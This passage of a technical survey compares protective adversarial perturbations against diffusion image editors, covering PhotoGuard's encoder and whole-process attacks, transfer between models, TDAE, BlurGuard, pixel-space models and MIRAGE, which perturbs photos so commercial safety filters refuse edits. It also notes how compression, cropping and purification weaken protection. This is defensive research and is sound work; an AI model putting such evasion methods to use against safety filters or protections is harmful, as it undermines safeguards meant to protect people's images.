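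| Pictures | Editor | PSNR: encoder | PSNR: whole-process | LPIPS: encoder | LPIPS: whole-process | Similarity: unprotected | Similarity: encoder | Similarity: whole-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SD 1.4 | 15.46 | 15.54 | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.743 | 0.663 | 0.675 |
| Generated | SD 2.0 | 12.48 | 12.73 | 0.634 | 0.611 | 0.694 | 0.606 | 0.628 |
| Generated | InstructPix2Pix | 16.02 | 15.89 | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
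| ImageNet-Edit | SD 1.4 | 14.58 | 14.44 | 0.602 | 0.551 | 0.714 | 0.652 | 0.663 |
| ImageNet-Edit | SD 2.0 | 12.69 | 12.30 | 0.661 | 0.628 | 0.677 | 0.595 | 0.623 |
| ImageNet-Edit | InstructPix2Pix | 14.33 | 14.99 | 0.549 | 0.519 | 0.803 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Generated | SD 3 | 19.24 | 18.71 | 0.452 | 0.465 | 0.768 | 0.733 | 0.723 |

On the first three editors, each attack leads on PSNR in three of the six comparisons, and the largest gap is 0.66 decibels. Most of the other metrics favor the encoder attack, which leads on similarity to the source, VIFp and FSIM in all six comparisons and on LPIPS in five. The whole-process attack leads on SSIM in four. It took about 27 times as long as the encoder attack on a GPU and did not transfer better overall.

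With longer, more detailed prompts, the encoder attack again had better LPIPS scores on all three models, by 0.011 to 0.034. In another test, with 100 pictures and instructions from the MagicBrush dataset, the two attacks had nearly equal PSNRs on InstructPix2Pix, 16.12 and 16.14.

Both attacks appear stronger on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where their PSNRs were between 14.5 and 14.8. A perturbation is unlikely to work better on a model the protector never used, so Stable Diffusion 2.0 may just change its edits more in response to any disturbance. Its edits also resemble the source less even without protection. A random-noise score for each editor would help separate this sensitivity from real protection, but Lee and colleagues give none.

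### The effect of a shared encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same image encoder, because their developers kept it fixed while training the denoiser further. InstructPix2Pix also keeps that encoder and changes the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has a newly trained denoiser and a different text encoder, but its latents are generally interchangeable with those of version 1, which suggests that its image encoder is the same or nearly the same.

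If two editors share an encoder, their outputs are $g_1(\mathcal{E}(x), c, n)$ and $g_2(\mathcal{E}(x), c, n)$, which differ only in the part after the encoder. The encoder attack's gradient depends on $\mathcal{E}$ and the target latent, so running the attack on the second model with the same settings would produce the same perturbation. A supposedly black-box test of this attack on the second model is therefore white-box with respect to the encoder, which is the component the attack targets.

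A whole-process perturbation also shifts the latent by the same amount in both models. But the protector chose that shift for its effect on the first denoiser, $g_1$, and the second, $g_2$, may respond differently. The encoder attack can't lose strength this way because it isn't fitted to a denoiser, so the test favours it. The test shows that protection can survive an update to the denoiser, which is useful because developers often reuse an encoder. It doesn't show that protection works on an unrelated editor.

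*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, calls transfer between related checkpoints "gray-box evidence" when their lineage is known. It treats transfer to unseen targets as a different level of evidence.

### Models with a different encoder

Stable Diffusion 3 is a harder test of transfer because its encoder produces 16 numbers at each position instead of four, and its denoiser is a transformer. A small perturbation $\delta$ shifts the latent of the new encoder $\mathcal{E}'$ by approximately $J_{\mathcal{E}'}\delta$, where $J_{\mathcal{E}'}$ is the encoder's Jacobian. Both attacks chose $\delta$ using gradients through the old encoder instead of $J_{\mathcal{E}'}$. The whole-process attack also fitted $\delta$ to the old denoiser, so it could lose more of its strength in transfer.

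The last row of the table shows the opposite result. Both attacks were weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, but the whole-process attack did better on all six metrics, including by 0.5 decibels on PSNR and 0.013 on LPIPS.

*Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (December 2025) gives a different answer. It tests every pairing of three editors on 100 pictures with their original editing instructions. The table groups the results by the forger's editor.

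| Forger's editor | Protector's model | PSNR: encoder | PSNR: whole-process | LPIPS: encoder | LPIPS: whole-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | SD 1.4 | 16.02 | 15.34 | 0.466 | 0.499 |
| SD 1.4 | InstructPix2Pix | 16.84 | 15.76 | 0.437 | 0.466 |
| SD 1.4 | SD 3 | 16.63 | 16.25 | 0.443 | 0.462 |
| InstructPix2Pix | InstructPix2Pix | 16.15 | 17.84 | 0.380 | 0.316 |
| InstructPix2Pix | SD 1.4 | 16.83 | 18.33 | 0.365 | 0.304 |
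| InstructPix2Pix | SD 3 | 18.50 | 18.61 | 0.338 | 0.301 |
| SD 3 | SD 3 | 18.14 | 18.43 | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| SD 3 | SD 1.4 | 20.72 | 21.22 | 0.326 | 0.332 |
| SD 3 | InstructPix2Pix | 20.76 | 22.08 | 0.322 | 0.245 |

The forger's editor is a better guide than the protector's model to which attack will be stronger. On both metrics, the whole-process attack was stronger whenever the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the encoder attack was stronger whenever the forger used InstructPix2Pix. The ranking was the same when the protector and forger used the same model, so it isn't specific to transfer. InstructPix2Pix takes the source latent as input at every denoising step, which may help the encoder attack because it damages that latent directly.

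Most of these results fit the shared-encoder explanation. On InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack lost 0.7 decibels when the protector used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.4 decibels when the protector used Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, perturbations from InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.4 were equally weak. The exception is on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where an encoder perturbation from InstructPix2Pix should have matched one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself but was 0.8 decibels worse, slightly behind the one from Stable Diffusion 3. Differences in random starts or code could explain this gap, but then other gaps of this size may not mean much either.

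The two papers' results for Stable Diffusion 3 conflict, and the size of the perturbations may explain why. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on generated pictures, the whole-process attack typically changed pixel values by 10.4 brightness levels and the encoder attack by 9.4. In the December 2025 paper, the changes for perturbations computed with InstructPix2Pix were 4.0 levels for the whole-process attack and 4.9 for the encoder attack. In both cases, the attack that changed the picture more also had the lower PSNR on Stable Diffusion 3.

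When the encoder changes, some of the attack's remaining effect may come from the amount of noise rather than its pattern. Gu and colleagues' random-noise score on Stable Diffusion 3 was 20.8 decibels, close to the transferred encoder attack's 20.7 and 20.8, although the pictures were different. A fair comparison of transfer would make the two perturbations the same size and include random noise of that size.

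### Optimising for transfer

The December 2025 paper also proposes a remedy, TDAE, which protectors can add to existing attacks. Its first component searches for perturbations whose effect changes little if the perturbation or the model changes slightly. Suppose that, near its peak, the loss falls by $\tfrac12 c u^2$ at a distance $u$, where $c$ is the curvature. If the best perturbation for another model lies a distance $u$ away, the drop is four times as large when the curvature is four times as high.

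TDAE therefore maximises the difference $L$ between the protected and clean edits while penalising steep gradients:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -L(\delta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_\delta L(\delta)\|_2$$

TDAE avoids the second derivatives needed to compute the penalty's gradient exactly. It takes a small trial step in the direction of the loss's gradient and measures how much the loss changes, so each iteration needs two ordinary gradients. With the whole-process attack, each iteration took 8.8 seconds, compared with 89.7 seconds for an earlier method that samples many nearby perturbations.

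The second component deals with differences in how models interpret a prompt. At regular intervals, the algorithm holds the picture fixed and adjusts the text embedding until the edit works again, then resumes optimising the picture against the adjusted embedding. The encoder attack doesn't involve text, so it can use only the first component.

When perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were tested on Stable Diffusion 3, TDAE lowered the whole-process attack's PSNR from 21.2 to 20.0 decibels. Its first component alone lowered the encoder attack's PSNR from 20.7 to 19.9. Across all the model pairs, TDAE lowered the whole-process attack's PSNR by 0.7 to 1.3 decibels in transfer tests and by 0.6 to 1.1 in same-model tests. It therefore strengthened the attacks but did little to narrow the gap between same-model and transfer results. Its perturbations were also slightly larger, which may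 account for part of the gain.

A protector could also optimise against several encoders at once. This suits the encoder attack because each extra encoder adds only one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Doing the same with the whole-process attack would require a complete editor, including its denoising chain, for each model.

### Compression, resizing and purification

Pictures often change before they reach an editor, because social networks compress and resize uploads and a forger may try to remove the perturbation. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so if a perturbation raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers the next by 16, the changes cancel. Compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and many perturbations lie in that detail. Diffusion-based purification can also remove much of a perturbation.

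In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection images lost under seven kinds of processing. For each picture, they used the result with the weakest remaining protection, as if a forger had tried all seven and chosen the best. PhotoGuard's FID between edits of clean and protected images fell from 202.0 to 92.2, or 46% of its original value. Three other protection methods retained between 39% and 48%.

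The PhotoGuard baseline appears to be the encoder attack, because its scores match those of the paper's own method without its new components, and that method uses the encoder loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a whole-process perturbation would survive better.

Lee and colleagues did compare the two, with JPEG compression and three diffusion-based purification methods:

| Processing before the edit | PSNR: encoder | PSNR: whole-process | LPIPS: encoder | LPIPS: whole-process |
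|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.75 | 14.71 | 0.584 | 0.552 |
| JPEG compression | 15.95 | 15.96 | 0.502 | 0.484 |
| Purification, range of three methods | 15.83–17.71 | 15.72–17.85 | 0.400–0.506 | 0.398–0.500 |

Compression and purification weakened both attacks by similar amounts and left them almost equally strong. The encoder attack's LPIPS lead of 0.032 shrank to 0.018 after compression, and after purification the gap was at most 0.010 in either direction. Similarity to the source also returned towards the unprotected value of 0.744. After the method that weakened the attacks most, it was 0.726 for the encoder attack and 0.723 for the whole-process attack, so the editor was again using most of the original content.

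This near-tie is unsurprising because processing changes the pixels before they reach the encoder. If it removes the pattern that shifts the latent, the shift disappears, whether the protector chose it by encoding a grey picture or by running the whole editor.

BlurGuard is designed to make the perturbation harder to separate from the photograph. Natural pictures have much less energy in fine detail than in broad shapes, but Kim and colleagues found that existing perturbations add too much energy at fine scales. Their method divides the picture into regions and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each, which keeps the overall distribution of detail close to the original. After the same worst-case processing, BlurGuard's FID fell only from 116.2 to 107.9. Its protection therefore lasts better, but it is weaker on unprocessed pictures, where PhotoGuard's FID was 202.0.

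Another approach is to apply random compression, resizing or cropping during optimisation and average the gradients. At Lee and colleagues' GPU speeds, averaging over 20 random changes per iteration would lengthen the encoder attack from 8 seconds to about 2 minutes 40 seconds, which is still shorter than an ordinary whole-process attack at three and a half minutes. The same averaging would lengthen the whole-process attack to 71 minutes. A protector with a fixed amount of GPU time may gain more by preparing an encoder attack for likely processing than by running a whole-process attack.

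### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

Perturbations can also help a forger. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that they can make edits follow the prompt more closely instead of fully disrupting them. According to the paper, a perturbation gives the diffusion model more flexibility to change noisy pixels, which strengthens the prompt's influence.

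This is plausible for the encoder attack in particular. If the latent carries less information about the photograph, the editor has less to preserve and can follow the prompt more freely. Losing the original completely would still frustrate a forger who needs the person to be identifiable, but a partial loss could be worse than no protection, for example if the face stays recognisable while the clothes and background become easier to replace.

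The whole-process attack aims to prevent this by making the editor ignore the prompt. How well that works depends on how the denoiser responds, and the denoiser differs in every transfer test above. PSNR and LPIPS don't take the prompt into account, so they can't show whether this part of the effect transfers.

### Commercial editors

In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested perturbations on three commercial editors, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image and xAI's Grok-Imagine-Image. They computed the PhotoGuard, TDAE and BlurGuard perturbations with Flux-Klein-4B, an open model, using a budget of 16/255. These included the whole-process attack, which they ran for 200 iterations with five gradient repetitions per update. Their encoder attack pushed the latent away from the original picture's latent instead of towards a target.

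The test used 100 pictures from an editing benchmark and 48 photographs of people. For the methods meant to spoil an edit, a Gemini model judged whether the edit had succeeded in the benchmark pictures and whether the edited photographs still showed the same person.

| Editor | PhotoGuard, encoder | PhotoGuard, whole-process | TDAE | BlurGuard | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 12.8% | 7.4% | 14.2% | 9.5% | 100.0% |
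| Gemini | 5.4% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% | 88.5% |
| Grok | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 94.0% |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 148. On that basis, each PhotoGuard attack succeeded 30 times in 444 attempts, and TDAE succeeded 50 times. These figures may still overstate the protection, because Nasery and colleagues don't report how often the judge marked edits of unprotected pictures as failures. Commercial editors sometimes fail to follow an instruction or alter a face even when the picture has no perturbation.

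The perturbations degraded edits by the local Flux model, so the weak results on commercial editors reflect a failure to transfer. Companies don't publish their editors' architectures, so someone protecting an image can't tell whether a commercial editor has an encoder similar to any public one. The results support the claim that these attacks fail on commercial systems, but not the broader claim that they don't transfer between diffusion models, because they worked well on relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

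MIRAGE, proposed by Nasery and colleagues, targets the safety filter instead of the image generator. Commercial editors check uploaded pictures for prohibited content and refuse to edit any they flag. MIRAGE adjusts a photograph so that eight public image-recognition and moderation models place it close to sexually explicit material, although it looks almost unchanged to a person. The company's own filter then tends to flag the photograph too, so the editor refuses every instruction. Transfer is easier between filters than between image generators because filters from different companies have a similar task.

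At a budget of 8/255, increasing the number of models used during optimisation from four to six raised the refusal rate on Grok from 52% to 77%, but using eight brought no further gain. The method takes about 15 minutes for a 1,024 by 1,024 picture on an A40 GPU, similar to the longest times measured for PhotoGuard's whole-process attack at lower resolution.

On the 48 photographs of people, MIRAGE's refusal rate stayed at 100% after compression, mild blurring or halving the picture's size. A crop like those on social media reduced it to 73–77%, and a determined forger with suitable software could reduce it to about 10% or less. Companies can also change their filters without notice, and Nasery and colleagues saw the success rate on Grok fluctuate during June. A social network's own filter might also misjudge the picture and block its owner from sharing it.

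A forger who edits with an open model on a home computer avoids the company's filter. Nasery and colleagues therefore tried adding a PhotoGuard-style objective, aimed at a known local model, to MIRAGE. In their examples, the commercial editors refused the resulting pictures and the local model produced degraded edits. A combined method could thus use PhotoGuard's attacks against open models and MIRAGE against commercial ones.

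### Immunization by model developers

In 2023, Salman and colleagues warned that their perturbations might not work on future models and that no perturbation would transfer perfectly. They proposed that companies developing image models offer a service for people and online platforms to immunize pictures against those companies' models, and that governments encourage or compel the companies to cooperate. To keep older protected pictures safe, developers would train each new model to respond to existing perturbations, in effect planting a backdoor.

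Such a service would have the editor's exact weights, so the perturbations would not need to transfer between models. It would also have less reason to use the whole-process attack, whose computing time is a serious obstacle for a service with millions of users. A developer who can train a model to react to a chosen pattern doesn't need to search for that pattern through the denoising chain.

Cooperation would not cover every editor. Forgers can keep using open models they have already downloaded, and could retrain newer ones to remove the planted response. A picture would also need protection against several companies' models within one perturbation budget, unless the companies agreed on a common pattern. That pattern would still have to survive compression and cropping. A cooperating company could instead have its editor detect protected pictures and block edits to them, as commercial editors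 already do with pictures that their safety filters flag.

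## Experiments that separate the encoder's role from the denoiser's

PhotoGuard's two attacks protected pictures about equally well in most of the comparisons above, although the whole-process attack takes far longer. Both may work by corrupting the latent. A whole-process gradient passes through the encoder to reach the pixels, so if tiny pixel changes can move the latent a long way, the optimisation may mostly exploit that weakness and gain little from the denoiser.

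A perturbation can affect the new content only through the latent, but it is not clear whether the damage depends only on how far the latent moves or also on the direction. Suppose an encoder attack moves the latent 10 units in a direction where each unit changes the finished edit by 0.2, for a total change of 2. Another attack moves it only 4 units, but in a direction where each unit changes the edit by 1, for a total change of 4. Finding that second direction requires information about the denoiser. If the denoiser responded about equally in every direction, that information wouldn't help, and the encoder attack would be enough.

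### How far the latent moves

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* that the encoder is the weak point and the denoiser is robust. They protected pictures with AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard's encoder attack, then divided the largest change in the latent by the largest change in the pixels, after normalising both. The ratio reached about 10, and it was high even for AdvDM, whose objective is to increase the denoiser's error.

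*VOID* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that Stable Diffusion 1's encoder can change its main output by at most 0.67 times the change in its input, and concludes that the encoder weakens perturbations. The two findings are compatible if the 0.67 refers to the total (Euclidean) size of the change. A 512 by 512 picture has 48 times as many numbers as its latent, so the change is spread over fewer numbers, and a typical latent number could change by up to about 4.7 times (0.67 × √48) as much as a typical pixel value. The same calculation gives 2.2 for Stable Diffusion 3, which has larger latents. Its encoder may therefore amplify an attacker's perturbation less, although the two models also scale their latents differently.

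*CAT* (2025) also found distorted latents with all nine protection methods it examined. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trained an encoder to resist small input changes, and the encoder withstood perturbations from Mist, which combines a latent objective with a denoiser objective. Both results would hold even if the direction of the latent shift mattered a great deal, because every successful perturbation has to move the latent, and an encoder that keeps the latent still will stop any of them.

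Xue and colleagues also compared edits of protected pictures with what the decoder produces from the corrupted latent without any denoising. The two looked alike. For instance, when the attack left a repeating pattern in the latent, the same pattern appeared in the edit. This suggests that the denoiser adds little, but the paper's example edits used strengths of only 0.2 and 0.3 and prompts such as "a portrait photo". An editor keeps most of its input at such low strengths anyway, so the resemblance would probably be weaker at the strength of 0.8 that Lee and colleagues used.

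### Attacking the latent directly

Xue and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the encoder and perturbing the latent itself. They used projected gradient descent to raise the denoiser's error, with a budget nearly ten times the one they allowed for pixels, but the denoiser's noise estimates remained reasonable. In further examples with budgets of 16, 32 and 256, the edits still resembled the perturbed input.

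Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on fine-tuning, in which a forger trains Stable Diffusion on pictures of one person or style. They optimised latents directly and trained the model on them. The style of the decoded latents changed unexpectedly, and the trained model reproduced that change with little further damage. Yang and colleagues concluded that an attack is much less effective without gradients from the encoder.

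These experiments show that the denoiser is robust to latents optimised to increase its error at randomly chosen noise levels. Neither paper ran a whole-process attack in latent space, so we don't know whether the denoiser is also robust to latents optimised to spoil the finished edit. Both papers also rely on example pictures for this evidence.

### Leaving out the denoiser's derivative

If the denoiser contributes little, a protector should be able to drop its derivative without losing much protection. Xue and colleagues did this to AdvDM. For one noise draw, AdvDM's gradient is

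$$\nabla_x L = 2a_t\,J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}\Big(\frac{\partial\hat n}{\partial z_t}\Big)^{\!\top}(\hat n - n)$$

Their version replaces the denoiser's derivative with the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x L \approx 2a_t\,J_{\mathcal{E}}^{\top}(\hat n - n)$$

The denoiser still runs forwards once per iteration, but the software stores none of its activations and sends no gradient back through it. This shortcut, called score distillation sampling (SDS), comes from work on generating 3D objects from text.

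Rearranging the noising formula gives $\hat n - n = (a_t/b_t)(z_0 - \hat z_0)$, so the shortcut's gradient points along the difference between the real latent and the denoiser's guess at it. Raising the denoiser's error moves the latent away from the guess, and lowering it does the opposite. At high noise levels the guess is blurry, which fits the paper's surprising finding that lowering the error also protects pictures, by blurring the edits.

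The table gives results for the strongest of three edit settings. FID and LPIPS compare the edits with the original pictures. In the last three columns, higher scores mean stronger protection. The final column comes from a survey in which 53 people ranked some of the methods.

| Method | Time | Memory | FID | LPIPS | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 83.9 | 0.165 | 1.16 |
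| AdvDM, raising the error | 65 s | 16 GB | 297.3 | 0.632 | 2.03 |
| SDS, raising the error | 30 s | 8 GB | 299.3 | 0.616 | – |
| AdvDM, lowering the error | 65 s | 16 GB | 221.1 | 0.692 | – |
| SDS, lowering the error | 30 s | 8 GB | 231.6 | 0.632 | 4.34 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 30 s | 8 GB | 375.3 | 0.578 | 3.23 |

Dropping the derivative halved the time and memory and barely changed FID. It lowered LPIPS by 0.016 when the attack raised the error and by 0.060 when the attack lowered it, so the attack was slightly weaker by that measure. The encoder attack had the highest FID, but people preferred the SDS attack that lowered the error.

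This is good evidence that the derivative of a single denoiser call adds little to AdvDM. It is weaker evidence about PhotoGuard's whole-process attack, which differentiates through several calls in sequence and which Xue and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to run. SDS still uses the denoiser's output to choose a direction for the latent, so its success doesn't mean that a protector can ignore the denoiser.

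### Attacking one component at a time

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) concluded instead that the denoiser is the most vulnerable part. Its experiments perturbed a picture so that one component's output differed as much as possible from its output on the clean picture. For components inside the denoiser, the objective covered every denoising step. Each attack had a budget of 0.1, about 25 brightness levels on the usual scale, and ran for 15 iterations through a 15-step chain. The test edits used 100 steps at a strength of 0.7.

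The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in image-to-image mode and for InstructPix2Pix. Lower scores mean stronger protection on both metrics. ResNet blocks are the denoiser's convolutional layers, and the "final latent" row refers to a small layer just before the decoder.

| Output that the attack changes | SD 1.5: PSNR | SD 1.5: CLIP | InstructPix2Pix: PSNR | InstructPix2Pix: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
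| Encoder | 15.58 | 33.82 | 9.89 | 33.94 |
| Denoiser's ResNet blocks | 11.82 | 29.89 | 11.87 | 31.65 |
| Denoiser's cross-attention | 16.22 | 34.48 | – | – |
| Final latent | 13.39 | 33.17 | 9.81 | 33.75 |
| Decoder (finished picture) | 15.05 | 34.14 | – | – |
| Random noise | 15.49 | 34.18 | 12.13 | 33.98 |
| No perturbation | – | 34.74 | – | 34.45 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, attacking the ResNet blocks lowered PSNR by 3.8 decibels more than attacking the encoder. The effect carried over to other prompts describing similar scenes, where PSNR was 11.92. With InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack changed the picture more, but the ResNet attack made it match the prompt less. This fits Salman and colleagues' expectation that an attack on the encoder alone leaves the prompt's influence intact.

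The encoder attack in this experiment was suspiciously weak. It did slightly worse than random noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas Salman and colleagues' version was clearly stronger than noise. Fifteen iterations without a target may not have been enough, so the experiment probably exaggerates the gap between encoder and denoiser attacks.

The decoder row is the most relevant one for PhotoGuard. An attack that changes the decoder's output changes the finished picture, so it is in effect a whole-process attack without a target. It was barely stronger than random noise, even though its gradient passed through the same 15-step chain as the ResNet attack's, so differentiating through the chain does not explain the ResNet attack's strength. The ResNet attack was probably stronger because its objective includes features from the early denoising steps, whose gradients pass through only a few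 denoiser calls to reach the photograph and so stay more reliable.

These results are consistent with the fact that the encoder carries the perturbation, since the ResNet attack also works by moving the latent. Its success suggests that some movements do much more damage than others and that the denoiser's features help find the more damaging ones. But the paper doesn't report how far each attack moved the latent, so the ResNet attack may just have moved it further.

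### Newer attacks on the encoder alone

Later encoder-only methods look for a better target than a grey picture's latent. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, use the fact that the encoder is a variational autoencoder. For each latent number it produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the latent is a random draw from that distribution. Their attack makes the distribution resemble one that carries no information about the picture, with a mean of zero and a fixed variance $v$:

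$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{v}-1+\ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The $\mu_i^2$ term acts like an ordinary encoder attack with a latent of zeros as its target. The variance terms are new, and their derivative with respect to $\sigma_i^2$ is $\tfrac12(1/v - 1/\sigma_i^2)$. This is very large in magnitude when the encoder is confident and $\sigma_i^2$ is small, which gives the attack a strong gradient toward a noisier latent. The variance may also be easier to disturb than the mean. *VOID* found that the variance output of Stable Diffusion 1's encoder is about eight times as sensitive to input changes as the mean, and its method also aims to increase the encoder's uncertainty. This part of either attack would not affect an editor that uses only the mean.

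Guo and colleagues attack only the encoder, which contains 3.39% of the model's parameters. They report equal or better protection than AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist and SDS, with less time and memory. In their examples, an edit with an empty prompt completely lost the structure of the original. They also tested instructions such as "add some snow" and "apply sunset lighting". They describe PhotoGuard as minimising distances between latents, so their baseline seems to be PhotoGuard's encoder attack. The result is evidence that an encoder-only attack can match methods that use the denoiser for one step at a time, but not that it can match a whole-process attack.

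Zheng and colleagues found some benefit in attacking the encoder and denoiser together. Their method steers the denoiser's predictions towards a chaotic pattern, and one version adds a term that moves the latent towards the same pattern. They describe this term as useful against image-to-image editing.

### Editors that have no encoder

Pixel-space diffusion models add noise to the picture itself and denoise it without compressing it first. If protection depends on a fragile encoder, it should fail on these models.

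In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) found that it did. They perturbed each picture to raise the denoiser's error at random noise levels, which takes one denoiser call at a time and no gradient through the denoising chain. The table shows their results with a budget of 16/255, scored against the original pictures.

| Model | Works on | FID: unprotected | FID: protected | LPIPS: unprotected | LPIPS: protected |
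|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DiT | Latents | 131 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Even a quarter of the budget raised FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 45 to 113, far more than the full budget did on any pixel-space model.

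Xue and Chen's explanation is that a denoiser learns to ignore noise, and a pixel perturbation is small compared with the noise the editor adds. If the editor mixes picture and noise in equal parts, a budget of 16/255 allows a change of 0.125 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If an encoder first magnified the change tenfold, the shift would be 1.25, which is larger than that standard deviation.

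They also tried PhotoGuard's whole-process attack on pixel-space models and judged it unsuccessful, but they show only example pictures as evidence. For latent models, they call it the strongest attack in the main text but say in the appendix that it has no dominant advantage over other methods.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models differ in resolution, training data and design. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF also receives a 64 by 64 version of the picture as a guide, and Xue and Chen left that guide unperturbed. The denoiser could use this clean copy to correct the damage.

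In purification tests, Stable Diffusion's edits of pictures protected with PhotoGuard had an FID of 375 without purification. FID was 385 after purification with a latent model and 220 after GrIDPure, which uses a pixel-space model. The latent purifier has to encode the protected picture first, which may be why it fails.

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not A Barrier*, replied that pixel-space models are vulnerable to a different objective. They agree that raising or lowering the denoiser's error does little. Their attack, AtkPDM, adds noise to the clean and protected pictures, runs the denoiser once on each, and increases the distance between the features in its middle block. It treats each set of features as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and uses the 2-Wasserstein distance between them:

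$$W_2^2 = \|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma'^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)$$

Each iteration uses one random noise level, so this attack doesn't differentiate through the chain either. Running 300 iterations on a V100 GPU takes about 300 seconds and 24 GB of memory. The attack limits how much the picture changes in the features of an image classifier, rather than how much each pixel changes.

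Shih and colleagues also ran AtkPDM on latent models, which allows a rough comparison of the same objective with and without an encoder. The first number in each cell below is the LPIPS distance between the protected and original pictures, which measures how visible the perturbation is. The second is the LPIPS distance between the edited versions of those two pictures.

| Pictures | Raising the error, pixel model | AtkPDM, pixel model | AtkPDM, latent model |
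|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.73 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.24 → 0.74 |
| Cats | 0.65 → 0.10 | 0.29 → 0.39 | 0.25 → 0.72 |
| Faces | 0.64 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.31 → 0.78 |

PSNR is less informative here, because it stays near 28 decibels even where SSIM falls to 0.14.

AtkPDM changed the pixel model's edits much more than the older objective did, with a less visible perturbation, so Xue and Chen's attacks failed partly because of their choice of objective. But on latent models, slightly less visible perturbations changed the edits almost twice as much. The encoder evidently makes an editor much easier to disrupt, though it isn't the only weakness. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their results on pixel models don't match those on latent models. Their main tests used 30 pictures for each pixel model and no text prompts, so they don't show whether the attack would stop an edit from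 following an instruction.

Yang and colleagues' measurements help explain why the choice of objective matters. When they raised the error of a pixel-space denoiser, the features in its early and middle blocks hardly changed. Features in the later blocks did change, but the differences shrank again before the output. AtkPDM targets the middle block directly, and in one example from Shih and colleagues, the disturbance grew with each denoising step instead of fading.

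### Separating distance from direction

The best evidence against a pure encoder explanation is that the denoiser can undo part of the damage. Gu and colleagues argue that later denoising steps may weaken a deviation in the latent, and *VOID* argues that the model treats a protective signal as noise and removes it. If an attack moves the latent close to that of a real grey picture, the denoiser probably won't correct it, but it may remove a shift that doesn't resemble any picture.

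On Stable Diffusion 3, Gu and colleagues' denoiser-aware method, SPIN, succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 58% for the encoder attack, even though it changed the pixels less. Its lead was smaller on InstructPix2Pix, at 94% to 83%. These results are consistent with Stable Diffusion 3's encoder giving an attacker less leverage than InstructPix2Pix's, but two editors are too few to establish this.

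An experiment could settle the matter by limiting how far the whole-process attack may move the latent:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x)\|_2\le\rho$$

Researchers would first run the encoder attack, record how far it moved the latent, and set $\rho$ to that distance and then to several fractions of it. They would weaken the encoder attack to match each fraction, and score both attacks on new prompts and seeds. If both attacks damaged the edits equally at each distance, the encoder explanation would be right and the denoiser's gradient would add nothing. If the whole-process attack did more damage at the same distance, its extra computation would be producing better directions in which to move the latent.

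As a quicker check that needs no new optimisation, researchers could take the latent shift from an existing whole-process perturbation, shuffle its values across positions, and add the result to the clean latent. Shuffling keeps the shift's length the same, so any loss of protection must come from the change in direction.

None of these papers reports either test. The constrained version would add little computation to a whole-process attack, which already computes the latent at every iteration. At the GPU speed Lee and colleagues measured, attacking 100 pictures at five values of $\rho$ would take about 30 hours.

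## Cheaper objectives that replace the full chain

A protector can use the denoiser to decide where to move the latent without running a complete edit. Protectors usually do this by optimising a surrogate objective, a quantity that takes less compute and is used in place of the finished picture, such as the denoiser's error at one noise level. The gradient then passes through the encoder and only one or a few denoiser calls. In several tests, these methods protected pictures better than the whole-process attack and took much less time.

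### One denoiser call at a time

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM to stop diffusion models from imitating painters. AdvDM is meant to lower the probability that the model assigns to the protected picture. That probability is impractical to compute, so AdvDM instead raises the denoiser's training loss, $\|n-\hat n\|^2$, with one denoiser call at a random noise level per iteration.

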